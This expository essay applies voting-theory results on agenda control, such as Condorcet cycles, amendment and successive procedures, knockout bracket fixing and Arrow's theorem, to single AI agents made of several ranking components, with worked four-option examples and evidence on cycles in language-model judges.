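# Agenda control inside a single agent: how the order of internal decisions can steer the outcome

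## How one agent can be described as a committee

Agenda control is influence over a group's decision that comes from choosing the order in which the group considers its options, or which options it compares. Political scientists and economists have studied it mainly in legislatures and committees, where a chair who picks the next proposal can sometimes steer the result without changing any member's opinion. A single agent, human or artificial, can be open to the same influence if it has several internal parts that rank the options differently and decide one step at a time. The part that picks the next comparison then has a role similar to the chair's.

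Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, describe an AI system that works roughly as follows. A single language model plays every role. One call to the model, the orchestrator, keeps a running record of the investigation but never attempts the problem itself. It has three moves: it can request a new solution along a direction it names, give several existing solutions to a worker to compare, or propose one solution as final, which sends it to a verifier that tries to refute it. The workers are fresh calls to the same model with no memory, so each has only the problem and whatever the orchestrator passed along. Two workers may well return different answers, and the orchestrator then chooses which of the competing solutions to have compared, and when. After 20 worker calls it can only propose a final answer, so a comparison it has put off may never happen unless the verifier objects, which refills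 the budget of calls.

In this system, the comparing worker tries to solve the problem using the candidate solutions as leads, and it can return an answer that none of them contained. Other systems take votes instead. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) has four models from different companies vote on which of their answers to give, and measures, among other things, how often the answer that received the first vote won. *Consilience* (2026) gives a controller five possible next moves for a group of agents, including challenging the leading option, asking the least-heard agent for a new fact, and ending the discussion with a final vote.

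Here, a component is any part of an agent that has its own ranking of the options and a say in the decision. It can be a separate program or just a criterion, such as cost or safety. Saying that a component "prefers" one option to another means only that it ranks that option higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes work that applies voting theory to decisions with several criteria by putting the criteria in place of people. Whether any real agent is enough like a committee for the theorems to hold is a separate question.

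The order-setting component determines which options the agent considers, in what order, and what each is compared with. Voting theorists call this component the agenda setter. It can have its own ranking of the options, and the interesting cases are usually those where it does. The default is the option the agent ends up with if no other option replaces it.

### Four options and three rankings

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, work through a small example about a legislature choosing among four policies, w, x, y and z. With components in place of legislators, the agent has three voting components with these rankings:

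| Component | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | z | w | x | y |
| Second | x | y | z | w |
| Third | y | z | w | x |

A fourth component sets the order of the votes but has no vote. It ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the default is z, which it ranks last.

Four options make six pairs. Take w against x. The first and third components rank w higher and the second ranks x higher, so w wins by two votes to one. The other five go the same way:

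| Pair | Components that back the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| w and x | first and third | w beats x, 2–1 |
| x and y | first and second | x beats y, 2–1 |
| y and z | second and third | y beats z, 2–1 |
| z and w | all three | z beats w, 3–0 |
| y and w | second and third | y beats w, 2–1 |
| z and x | first and third | z beats x, 2–1 |

This record of which option beats which is called the majority relation. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (Horan, 2021) defines x as beating y when more than half of the voters rank x above y. If the number of voters is odd and no ranking contains ties, every pair has exactly one winner. The relation doesn't record margins, so z's unanimous win over w counts the same as any of the 2–1 wins.

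An option that beats every other option in these pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such votes in the eighteenth century. In the example, the majority preferences form a cycle in which w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. Each option loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. No component's own ranking contains a cycle, and one appears only when majority voting combines the rankings.

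Without w, the rankings are z, x, y for the first component; x, y, z for the second; and y, z, x for the third. This is the paradox Condorcet published in 1785, in which three voters rank three options in rotated order and the majority preferences form a cycle. All three voting components rank w directly below z, so w has the same results as z against the other two options. Both beat x and lose to y.

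The example is a hard case for the order-setting component because its preferred option, w, is the only one that all three voting components rank below the default. In a direct vote against the default, w would lose 3–0, but some orders of comparison still end in w.

### Kinds of agenda

An agenda is the full plan of comparisons or sub-decisions that leads to one final outcome. Horan draws it as a tree in which each fork is a yes-or-no question that the majority answers. Each answer rules out at least one option, and every path ends at a single option. These trees can have quite different shapes.

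In the most familiar kind, options enter one at a time, and each is compared with the current winner. Parliamentary scholars call this the amendment procedure, and Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) list Britain, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and the US Congress among its users in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*. If the default is z and the other options enter in the order x, w, y, then z beats x and w but loses to y, so the agent ends with y. If they enter in the order y, w, x, then y beats z and w but loses to x, so the agent ends with x. In the version that Ali and colleagues study, the setter also need not propose every option. The setter proposes one option in each of a fixed number of rounds, and the winner after the last round is the decision.

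A knockout bracket works like the final rounds of a tennis tournament. *Knockout Tournaments Admitting All Candidates as Winners* (De Baets and De Santis, 2024) describes a version in which the options start in some order and each is compared with its neighbour. The majority eliminates one of each pair, and the survivors are paired again in the same order until one remains. With four options, pairing z with w and x with y sends z and x to the final, which z wins. Pairing z with y and w with x sends y and w to the final, which y wins. The winner of a four-option bracket must win two comparisons, whereas an option that enters last under the amendment procedure needs to win only one. In computer science, the Tournament Fixing Problem is to decide whether some initial placement of the players makes a chosen favourite win. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (2026) traces this line of research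 to a 2009 paper by Vu, Altman and Shoham.

Both of those procedures compare only single options. A third kind of agenda divides the options into two sets, keeps one, and repeats this until one option is left. For example, the agent might first choose between {z, w} and {x, y}, and then choose within the winning set. The successive procedure, which the parliaments of Germany, France, Spain and Norway use, is a special case in which each vote sets one option against all those still to come, and the first option to win a majority is chosen.

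Here it is less clear what it means for a component to vote for what it likes better. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (2017) points out that non-strategic voting has a plain meaning under the amendment procedure but a less obvious one under the successive procedure. The usual assumption is that each component votes for the set containing its favourite remaining option. The first component then votes for {z, w}, because z is its favourite, and the other two vote for {x, y}. {x, y} wins, and then x beats y.

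But the result can depend on the assumption that each component compares sets by their best option. The third component helped bring about x, the option it ranks last. If each component had compared the worst option in each set instead, the first and third would have chosen {z, w}, and the agent would have ended with z.

A Condorcet winner can lose under the successive procedure if voters accept an option only when they prefer it to all those remaining. Bredereck and colleagues give an example with three voters, who rank the options a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Option a is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others 2–1. But if the vote on a comes first, only the first voter accepts it, so a is eliminated and b then beats c. Under the amendment procedure, a wins in any order.

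The last kind of agenda breaks the decision into parts. Suppose the agent must choose whether to travel by train or plane, and on Monday or Tuesday. Let z be the Monday train, w the Tuesday train, x the Monday plane and y the Tuesday plane. Settling the transport first divides {z, w} from {x, y}, and settling the day first divides {z, x} from {w, y}. If each component again picks the side that holds its favourite, settling the transport first leads to the Monday plane, and settling the day first leads to the Monday train.

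Conitzer, Lang and Xia explain in *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?* that groups decide issues one at a time, despite the influence this gives the chair, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of issues. Ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 combinations, too many for anyone to rank comfortably.

*Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (2023) calls such voting sequential if the voters learn the result on each issue before they vote on the next, and simultaneous if they learn all the results together. It also defines separable preferences, which make it easy to vote on issues separately. A voter's preferences are separable if their ranking of the choices on one issue stays the same however the other issues turn out. The first two components in the trip example have separable preferences, since both want Monday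 whatever the transport and each has one preferred transport whatever the day. The third wants Tuesday if the agent flies and Monday if it takes the train, so it can't choose well between the days until it knows the transport.

### Fixed plans, moving plans and foresight

The component that sets the order may have to lay out the whole sequence before the first vote. Ali and colleagues call this a fixed agenda, in which the proposals come in the announced order whatever passes, as in a bracket drawn up on a board. In what they call real-time agenda control, the component picks each new proposal after the previous vote, once it is known which option survived. The orchestrator in ODSA and the controller in *Consilience* both work this way.

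A setter that chooses its proposals step by step can respond to events, but it cannot commit to a later proposal that it will no longer want to make when the time comes. This can reduce its power, because sometimes the promise or threat of that proposal would have won an earlier vote.

That only matters if the voting components look ahead. So far the components in the example have voted myopically, which much of the literature calls sincere voting. At each step, each one backs the side it likes better now, without predicting what comes later. A foresighted component backs the side that leads to the final outcome it likes better, which the literature calls sophisticated voting. It works this out backwards. At the last step there is nothing left to predict, so it votes for the option it prefers, as a myopic component would. At the step before, it already knows which option each branch will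 end in, so it chooses between those two endings. The same reasoning carries back to the first vote.

In the earlier division into {z, w} and {x, y}, a component that looks ahead can see that z will win the first set and x the second, so the opening vote is really a choice between z and x. The second component still votes for {x, y}, but the third switches to {z, w} because it ranks z second and x last. The agent ends with z, whereas myopic voting gave x under the same rankings and agenda.

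This kind of foresight requires a lot of the components. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, model it with voters who are perfectly rational and know one another's preferences. A component with foresight must also know the rest of the agenda or be able to predict what the order-setting component will do next. Each worker in ODSA has only the problem and the current solutions, with no information about which comparison comes next.

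## When the order can change the result at all

An order-setting component has influence only if a different order could have led to a different result. To test for this, one has to know what the agent would choose from each set of options it might meet along the way. Suppose the agent divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses again among the survivors. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, worked out what choices must be like if the division is never to matter. Write C(A) for whatever the agent chooses from a set A. Its choices are path independent if, for all sets A and B,

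C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

The left side is a choice from everything at once, and the right side is a choice among the winners of two smaller contests.

Majority voting fails this test in the four-option example, even with w left out. The majority picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {z, x}. If the agent decides between x and y first, it then compares x with z, and z wins. If it decides between y and z first, it then compares y with x, and x wins. The formula requires both results to equal C({x, y, z}), which is impossible.

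This argument works for any agent that always picks exactly one option. Say that x ranks above y if the agent picks x from {x, y}. A cycle of three options would give conflicting results, as in the example above, so path independence rules out such cycles. Since every pair has a winner and no three options form a cycle, the options form a single ranking. The formula also allows any set to be built up one option at a time, and the agent ends up picking the top-ranked option because it wins every comparison it enters. So an agent that always picks one option is path independent only if it chooses by a fixed ranking.

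That is a demanding standard, because it covers every set of options the agent could face. For one decision under the amendment procedure, with an odd number of myopic components and no ties, the order matters exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner survives whenever it enters. If there is none, take any option a and some rival b that beats it, and let b enter last. Either a has already lost by then, or it loses to b. Every option therefore fails under some order, and no option wins under all of them. (A Condorcet winner gives less protection when the agent settles the parts of a decision one after another.)

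An agent that may return a shortlist has more freedom. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, restate a 1981 result of Aizerman and Malishevski that a shortlisting agent is path independent exactly when there is some finite collection of rankings such that its shortlist always consists of the options that each ranking places first. They describe these rankings as the agent's "multiple selves". In the example the shortlist is {x, y, z}, because each of those comes first in at least one ranking and w comes first in none. The agent gets this shortlist however it divides the options, but it still has to pick one of the three.

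### One agent with several rankings

An agent with a single settled ranking automatically passes Plott's test, and many writers assume that an individual has one. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, describes this as the commonplace view. On this view, a person's choices accurately reflect their underlying values, and theorists show that choices meeting certain axioms amount to maximising expected utility. Kavka's title puts the contrast between individuals and groups in question. His concern was inner conflict, which he thought could take the form of a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Moreh (1993) commented on the article, and Kavka defended the idea the same year in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*.

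A cycle doesn't even require the parts to act against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experimenters had found cycles in people's preferences between pairs of options, and in 1954 Kenneth May suggested that these arise because people prefer whichever option is better on more criteria. If the three voting components in the example stand for price, speed and comfort, an agent that follows May's rule has the majority relation already described.

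May also drew on Arrow's theorem, which covers far more than majority voting. Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn any set of individual rankings into one overall ranking. With components in place of people, his conditions are these:

- The rule works for every possible combination of component rankings.
- Its output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every component ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking.
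- The overall order of x and y depends only on how the components order x and y.
- No component is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences always become the agent's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options and a finite number of components. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except the second.

Plott, Little and Parks (1975), in *Individual Choice when Objects have "Ordinal" Properties*, reached a matching result for a single chooser. Suppose a person compares objects by properties that can be ranked but not measured, such as comfort. They summarise the result "in very loose terms" by saying that if the person's choices are transitive, one property dictates them. The person compares the objects on that property first, and the other properties can matter only if there is a tie.

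In the 1950s James Buchanan objected that Arrow should not expect a group to be as consistent as a person. Arrow answered in his second edition that a ranking makes the final choice independent of the path to it. Buchanan's objection is much weaker when the "group" is one agent, since people normally expect an individual to be consistent.

Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that the theorem doesn't carry over to a person weighing moral values. Unlike a voter, whose ranking of the options can change, a value such as kindness can rank a given set of options in only one way, so there is no reason to require a rule that handles every combination of rankings. This objection blocks the proof that every rule must fail. But if the fixed rankings happen to form a cycle, the result of majority voting over them will still depend on the order. The objection also seems weaker for components that are calls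 to a language model, since their rankings can vary with the prompt.

### Could the agent just add up the scores?

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with committees is that a committee counts votes because its members have no shared unit for how much they care, while a single agent may well have one. Each component could score the options on a common scale and the agent could add up the scores, which would give it a single utility function. The forum post *Why Subagents?* summarises the usual theoretical support for this picture, which is that various "coherence theorems" imply that a system wastes resources or can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximises some utility function.

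Here are scores that fit the rankings in the example:

| Component | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 18 | 20 |

The agent chooses z in every order, because the totals stay the same from one comparison to the next. In a vote, y would beat z by two to one, but here the first component's strong preference for z outweighs the other two components' preferences for y. If an agent really works like this, the component that sets the order can't use it to steer the outcome.

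Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that numerical scores escape Arrow's result only if they are comparable between individuals. Standard utility theory lets each component's scale have any zero and unit, so doubling all of the second component's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. But the totals become 11, 23, 26 and 21, and the agent now chooses y. The agent therefore needs exchange rates between components, and in at least three situations nothing reliable sets them.

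In one case, there is no agreed way to trade one criterion off against another. Binder (2019), in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, treats a person's conflicting values as an aggregation problem of this sort, and mentions Joseph Raz's point that many parents would find ranking their children against sums of money inconsistent with being a parent. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, argues more generally that any rational agent, including a group or a machine, may have to act while such a conflict is unresolved.

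In one of Levi's examples, a person can have $1 million for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. By expected utility, the certain million is better only if going from nothing to $1 million is worth more than ten times as much as going from $1 million to $5 million. Levi thinks a sensible person may have no answer to whether it is. They can still take the certain million because its worst case is better, without having decided that it is better overall.

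Levi reads Arrow's theorem in the same way. He argues that Arrow's conditions exclude every resolution of the conflict, and that the contradiction arises because Arrow demands a resolution anyway. Levi would drop the demand for a single ranking. He doesn't think that comparisons between people are always impossible, so his argument allows for agents that have a common scale. But an agent without such a scale needs a fallback rule, and applying a fallback at every step can bring back order dependence.

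In other agents, the components may output only rankings or votes, as the four models in *Beyond the Strongest LLM* do when they vote on an answer. An agent could turn rankings into scores with the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each component ranks it. But Kretz and Puppe show that the result can change with the set of options if the agent recounts the points for each new set. In their example, two voters rank the options x, y, z, two rank them z, x, y, and three rank them y, z, x. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, y wins with 8 points, ahead of z with 7 and x with 6. But if x and y are the only options, x wins by four votes to three. An agent that compares x and y first then compares x with z and ends with z. If it starts with y and z instead, y wins that comparison but then loses to x.

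The agent could instead count the points once, over all the options, and keep them fixed. The order of comparison would then no longer matter, but the result between x and y would depend on where the voters place z. If the three voters who rank y first moved z from second place to last, x would overtake y by 9 points to 8, even though no voter had changed how they rank x against y. Whoever chooses the list of options would then have some of the influence that the component setting the order had lost.

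Grades need less information than full scores. If every component grades each option as, say, good, acceptable or poor, the agent can rank the options by their median grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But "good" must mean the same thing for every component. If the components' thresholds can differ widely, a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

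Components may still misstate how strongly they favour an option. In the table above, the second component ranks y above z. If it raises its score for y from 8 to 10 and cuts its score for z from 1 to 0, y wins by 20 to 19, with all scores still between 0 and 10. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have answered a similar complaint about his voting method by saying that he intended it for honest people. A component with badly calibrated scores can have the same effect without any dishonesty.

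So the objection holds for agents that have trustworthy scores and have settled how much of one goal to give up for another. For other agents, the order of decisions can change the result, much as it can for a committee.

### The price of order independence

If the agent has only rankings, it can still avoid order dependence, but some components then get special powers. How much power they get depends on how consistent the overall preference has to be.

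By Arrow's theorem, if a rule for three or more options is fully transitive, including for ties, and meets his four conditions besides non-dictatorship, then one component is a dictator. The other components matter only where the dictator is indifferent.

Plott found that a quasi-transitive overall preference is enough for path independence. Strict preferences must then be transitive, but ties need not be. The agent might treat x and y as tied, and y and z as tied, while preferring x to z. Sen had shown in 1969 that this weaker demand is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, though he noted that people would not generally find his rule attractive. Allan Gibbard then proved that every rule of this kind is an oligarchy. Some group of components determines the overall preference whenever all its members strictly agree, and each member can block any strict preference that goes against its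 own.

Suppose all three voting components in the example are oligarchs. They agree only that z is better than w, so the other five pairs are ties, which leaves the agent with x, y and z. A larger oligarchy tends to leave more ties.

The agent also has to carry those ties forward to the end. Suppose instead that the order-setting component, which ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, breaks each tie as it comes up. It compares w with x and keeps w, compares y with z and keeps y, and then compares w with y and keeps w. Every voting component ranks z above w, but the agent still ends up with w because it never compares the two.

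Kretz and Puppe get similar results when components may return shortlists. They require a stronger form of independence, in which whether the agent shortlists x from a set depends only on which components would shortlist x from that set. They also require that extra support never hurts an option and that the agent follows its components when they all choose alike. If the choices of the agent and its components must all be path independent, the agent's shortlist has to combine the shortlists of some fixed group of components. This can exclude compromises. If one component ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, the combined shortlist is a and c, although b is neither component's last choice.

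Acyclicity is weaker still and requires only that strict preferences never form a loop. It guarantees that every finite set contains at least one unbeaten option. Suppose that a rule compares options in pairs, treats all options alike, accepts every combination of rankings and never counts extra support against an option. If there are at least as many options as components, such a rule can avoid cycles only by giving at least one component a veto. Without a veto, all the components but one can always outvote the one left out. If there are as many options as components and the rankings are rotated, as in Condorcet's paradox, each option beats the next with only one component opposed, and the last beats the first in the same way, which makes a cycle.

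With fewer options, the veto may be unnecessary. Four components choosing among three options can avoid cycles by requiring three votes out of four. A cycle would need three such majorities, and at least one component would belong to all three. That component's own ranking would then have to be cyclic.

Even then, the order can have some effect. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and x and z tie. If the agent considers all three together, only x is unbeaten. If it compares x with y first and discards y, nothing is left that beats z, so both x and z remain.

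A lottery avoids both special powers and order dependence, but it leaves some decisions to chance. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of choosing probabilities for the options so that no other set of probabilities beats them in expected pairwise support. Such a lottery always exists, and it puts all the probability on a Condorcet winner if there is one. In the four-option example, it gives x, y and z a one-third chance each and w none.

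### How often language-model judgments form cycles

None of these drawbacks is worth accepting if cycles hardly ever occur. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) offer some evidence on how often they occur when language models act as judges. They took the scores that ten such judges had given to the answers of 63 AI systems on the Arena-Hard benchmark. They sorted the systems by ability into nine groups of seven and divided 200 questions into 40 blocks of five. Each combination of judge, group and block is a profile, for a total of 3,600. Within a profile, each question is treated as a voter whose ranking of the seven systems comes from the judge's scores, and the majority over the five questions decides each pair.

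Of the 3,600 profiles, 1,249 (34.7%) contained a cycle of three systems. The share was lowest in the weakest group, at 22.25%, and highest in a group in the lower middle of the ability range, at 40.75%. The cycles come from pooling the questions' rankings, because each ranking is based on numerical scores and can't contain a cycle itself.

However, each profile combines a single judge's verdicts on several questions, much like May's person with several criteria. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a panel of different judges would form a cycle. The systems in each group were also close in ability. Cycles would probably be rarer in a mixed field, where one system is more likely to win on most questions, although an agent's last few contenders may well be close too. With only five questions per profile, some cycles may be due to chance and might disappear with more questions, but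 an agent that has only those five results would still face them.

The count also includes cycles that would not affect the final choice. A profile counts as cyclic if any three of its seven systems form a loop, even if another system beats all the others and would therefore win a series of pairwise votes in any order. Liu and colleagues do not report how many profiles lacked a Condorcet winner.

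The 34.7% also does not apply to smaller choices. Seven systems make 35 trios, and one cyclic trio makes the whole profile count as cyclic. At most 14 of the 35 trios can be cyclic in any profile. A trio drawn at random from these profiles would therefore form a cycle about 1% to 14% of the time. For an agent choosing among three options, the order of pairwise votes would decide the result that often.

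## Working out which options an order or a pairing can make win

If the components vote myopically and there are few options, the majority relation is enough to work out by hand which results an order-setting component can bring about. The relation can be drawn as a diagram in which each option is a point and an arrow runs from the winner of each pairwise vote to the loser. The four-option example has six arrows: w→x, x→y, y→z, z→w, y→w and z→x. As before, the number of components is odd and no ranking contains ties.

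A chain is a path that follows the arrows. Because w beats x, x beats y and y beats z, a chain from w reaches every other option, even though w beats only x directly. When options enter one at a time, an option can win under some order exactly when chains from it reach all the others.

Building such an order starts by counting the fewest arrows from the favoured option to each of the others. Options then enter from furthest to nearest, with the favoured option last. If w is the favoured option, x is one arrow away, y is two and z is three, so the order is z, y, x, w. Then y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x. This also works for longer lists, because every other option loses to at least one option that is a step closer to the favoured one. Whatever survives from the furthest group loses to something in the next group, and so on until the favoured option meets an option that it beats directly.

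### The top cycle

You can also find all the possible winners at once by computing the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members all beat everything outside it. An option with the most pairwise wins always belongs to this set, because every member beats all the outside options, while an outside option can beat only other outside options. You can therefore start with that option, add every option that beats it, then every option that beats one of those, and continue until no outside option beats a member.

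In the example, y and z have two wins each. A search starting from y first adds x, which beats y, and then adds w and z, which both beat x, so the top cycle contains all four options. If there is a Condorcet winner, the search stops immediately, because nothing beats it.

Bredereck and colleagues credit Nicholas Miller with showing in 1977 that the top cycle contains exactly the options that can win under the amendment procedure. An outside option can't win because the first member to enter beats whatever has survived, and after that only another member can replace it. To show that every member can win, Bredereck and colleagues use a loop that follows the arrows through each member once. Such a loop always exists if the top cycle has more than one member. If the members enter in the reverse of the loop's order, ending with the favoured one, each beats the one before it. Outside options can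 enter at any point, since they can't beat a member.

The loop in the example runs from w to x to y to z and back to w. The order y, x, w, z makes z win.

This limit on the order-setting component holds only if at least one member of the top cycle enters. In the version that Ali and colleagues study, the setter may leave options out, so even a Condorcet winner can't win if nobody proposes it. With myopic voters, whether an option can win depends on whether a chain leads from it to the default.

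### Counting the orders

Four options can enter in 24 orders. The last entrant is always compared with whichever option survived from the other three, so it helps to sort the orders by which option enters last.

| Last to enter | w wins | x wins | y wins | z wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All 24 orders | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

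If x enters last, y always survives to face it because y beats both w and z, and then x beats y. If y enters last, z survives because it beats both w and x, and then y beats z.

The other two rows involve cycles. If w enters last, the first three are x, y and z, and whichever of them comes third survives to face w. Since w beats only x, it wins in just two of the six orders, y, z, x, w and z, y, x, w. If z enters last, the first three are w, x and y, which also form a cycle, so each survives in two of the six orders. Since z beats w and x but loses to y, it wins in four.

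The last entrant wins in 18 of the 24 orders, and the third entrant wins in the other six. An option that enters first or second never wins, because it would have to beat all three others, and only a Condorcet winner can do that.

Late entry helps in longer lists as well. An option that wins from some position beats the survivor it meets and everything that enters afterwards. If it enters later instead, with the rest of the order unchanged, it meets either the same survivor or one of those later entrants. It beats all of them, so it still wins. But entering late isn't always enough to win. For example, w loses four of the six times it enters last.

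If the default has to enter first, six orders remain. Of the orders that begin with z, three end in y, two in x and one in w. The order-setting component in the example ranks w first, so if it has to put every option forward, only one order gives it what it wants. (These counts assume myopic components, and foresighted ones may vote differently in the early rounds.)

The successive procedure gives slightly different figures. Over the same 24 orders, w wins 2, x wins 4, y wins 10 and z wins 8. In the order z, y, w, x, only the first component ranks z first, so z is rejected. Only the third component ranks y first among the remaining three options, so y is rejected too, and then w beats x. The agent ends with w, although all three components prefer z to w.

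### Balanced brackets

A balanced bracket gives the order-setting component fewer possibilities. Blažej, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *On Controlling Knockout Tournaments Without Perfect Information*, give the number of different brackets for n options as n!/2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is a power of two. The formula divides the n! placements by 2 for each of the n − 1 comparisons, because swapping the two sides of a comparison changes nothing. Four options therefore have 24/8 = 3 brackets:

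| First-round pairs | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| z–w and x–y | z against x | z |
| z–y and w–x | y against w | y |
| z–x and w–y | z against y | y |

No bracket can make w or x win, because each beats only one other option and the winner of a four-option bracket needs two wins. A bracket of n options requires log₂ n wins, which is three for eight options and four for sixteen. The last option to enter a sequence needs only one win, however many options there are.

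A bracket also can't produce a winner from outside the top cycle, because every option in the top cycle beats every option outside it. So choosing the pairings in a balanced bracket never gives more possible winners than choosing the order of a sequence, and in this example it gives only half as many.

*Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2015) proves that an option with the most pairwise wins can always win some balanced bracket. It also restates a more general result, that an option can do this if it beats at least n/2 others and reaches the rest by chains of two arrows. In the example, y and z meet this condition. x reaches everything within two arrows but fails the condition because it has only one direct win.

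A bracket may give much weaker protection when there are many options. Kim and colleagues studied random tournaments in which the options are ranked by strength, but the weaker option has a small probability of winning each comparison. They proved that in a large tournament of n options, almost certainly every option can win under some bracket if that probability is at least a constant times (ln n)/n. For 1,024 options, (ln n)/n is about 0.7%.

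### Finding an order or a bracket in a longer list

Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible entry orders, but the order-setting component doesn't have to try them all. Bredereck and colleagues' algorithm for the amendment procedure takes time proportional to nm² + m³, where n is the number of voters and m is the number of options. With five components voting on 100 options, that is roughly a million steps.

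Their algorithm for the successive procedure builds the order from back to front. It puts the favoured option last, then places in front of it any option that a majority does not rank above everything behind it, since the agent will reject that option when its turn comes. It repeats this step until it has placed every option. If it reaches a point where it can't place any of the remaining options, no order makes the favoured option win. The algorithm needs only about nm² steps.

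The successive procedure is also open to more manipulation. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, notes that if an option can win under the amendment procedure in some order, it can also win under the successive procedure in some order. The reverse is false, since the successive procedure can reject a Condorcet winner. However, Yang found that when the order is fixed and the controller may only add or remove options, working out which ones to add or remove is computationally easy under the amendment procedure but hard under the successive procedure.

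An efficient algorithm for finding an order that makes a given option win is useful only if such an order exists. Bredereck and colleagues tested theirs on 135 sets of real-world rankings from Preflib, a public library of preference data. For each set, they measured the share of options other than the original winner that could win under a different order. Under the amendment procedure, the average was zero for the 108 sets with three or four options and 3.5% for those with more. Under the successive procedure, it was 15.7% for the smaller sets and 8.1% for the larger ones. All 108 smaller sets must have had a Condorcet winner, because even one cycle would have raised the amendment average above zero.

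That is reassuring about order dependence in general, but it may not hold for artificial agents, since *Close and Sort* found that cycles were common among language models' judgments.

Finding a bracket that makes a chosen option win is much harder. Haris Aziz and colleagues proved in 2014 that the problem is NP-complete. This means nobody knows a method whose running time grows only as a power of the number of options, and such a method would also solve a huge range of other hard problems. *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces the improvements since then. The best general algorithms take time roughly proportional to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of options.

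This is hardly an obstacle for a short list. One method works up from small groups. It first records the winner of every pair. For each group of four, it then checks the three ways to split the group into pairs and records which options can win. An option can win a larger group if it can win one half and beats some option that can win the other half. Sixteen options have 638,512,875 brackets, but this method examines only about 460,000 splits. With 64 options, 2ⁿ is about 18 billion billion, and the computation becomes difficult.

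Liu, Peng and colleagues show that the problem is still tractable for long lists if the favoured option beats only a few others, or if only a few others beat it. In the first case, for example, an option that beats only four others can't win a bracket of more than 16 options, so the answer is no unless the bracket is small.

The favourite can win a bracket only if other options eliminate the ones that beat it before it has to face them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* shows that if fewer than log₂ n of the n options beat the favourite and some bracket makes it win, then it also wins under a bracket that eliminates at least one of those rivals in every round until none remain.

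But the problem can remain NP-hard even when the tournament looks almost orderly. It is NP-hard even if deleting a single pairwise result would remove the favourite from every cycle, and also if there are no cycles among the options that beat the favourite or among the options it beats.

Both papers also prove that the method for a favourite with few wins is close to the fastest possible, but the proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported in *Computational Complexity*. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026), OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The hypothesis therefore no longer gives a reason to rule out faster methods.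 Bracket fixing is still NP-complete, because that result doesn't rely on the hypothesis. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but not polynomial, so it leaves the question of P versus NP open.

### When the rankings are partly unknown

For the order-setting component to control a sequence of pairwise votes on n options, n − 1 majority results are enough if they form a chain through all the options. It doesn't need the components' full rankings or the whole majority relation. For example, the order z, y, x, w leads to w because y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x, and the other three pairs never meet. The successive procedure requires more information, including how many other components rank an option above everything still to come.

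A small mistake about one component's ranking can still ruin the plan. Suppose the third component actually ranks x just above w, giving y, z, x, w. Then x beats w by two votes to one, and w loses to every other option, so it drops out of the top cycle and can't win under any order. With the order z, y, x, w, the winner is now x.

Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, studied what one can infer when some of the rankings are missing. They show why looking only at the arrows can be misleading. Suppose there is one voter, who has said only that A is better than B. Going by the arrows alone, there could still be arrows from B to C and from C to A, and then B would win if A met C first. But those preferences would form a cycle, which a single voter's ranking can't contain, so B loses whatever the rest of the ranking is.

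It is easy to check whether an option is certain to win regardless of the order and the missing preferences. Pini and colleagues found that it can be hard to tell whether an option wins for at least one order and one way of filling in those preferences. If the votes have different weights, this problem is NP-complete even with only three options, because it can amount to deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum. The same is true if the agenda must be balanced.

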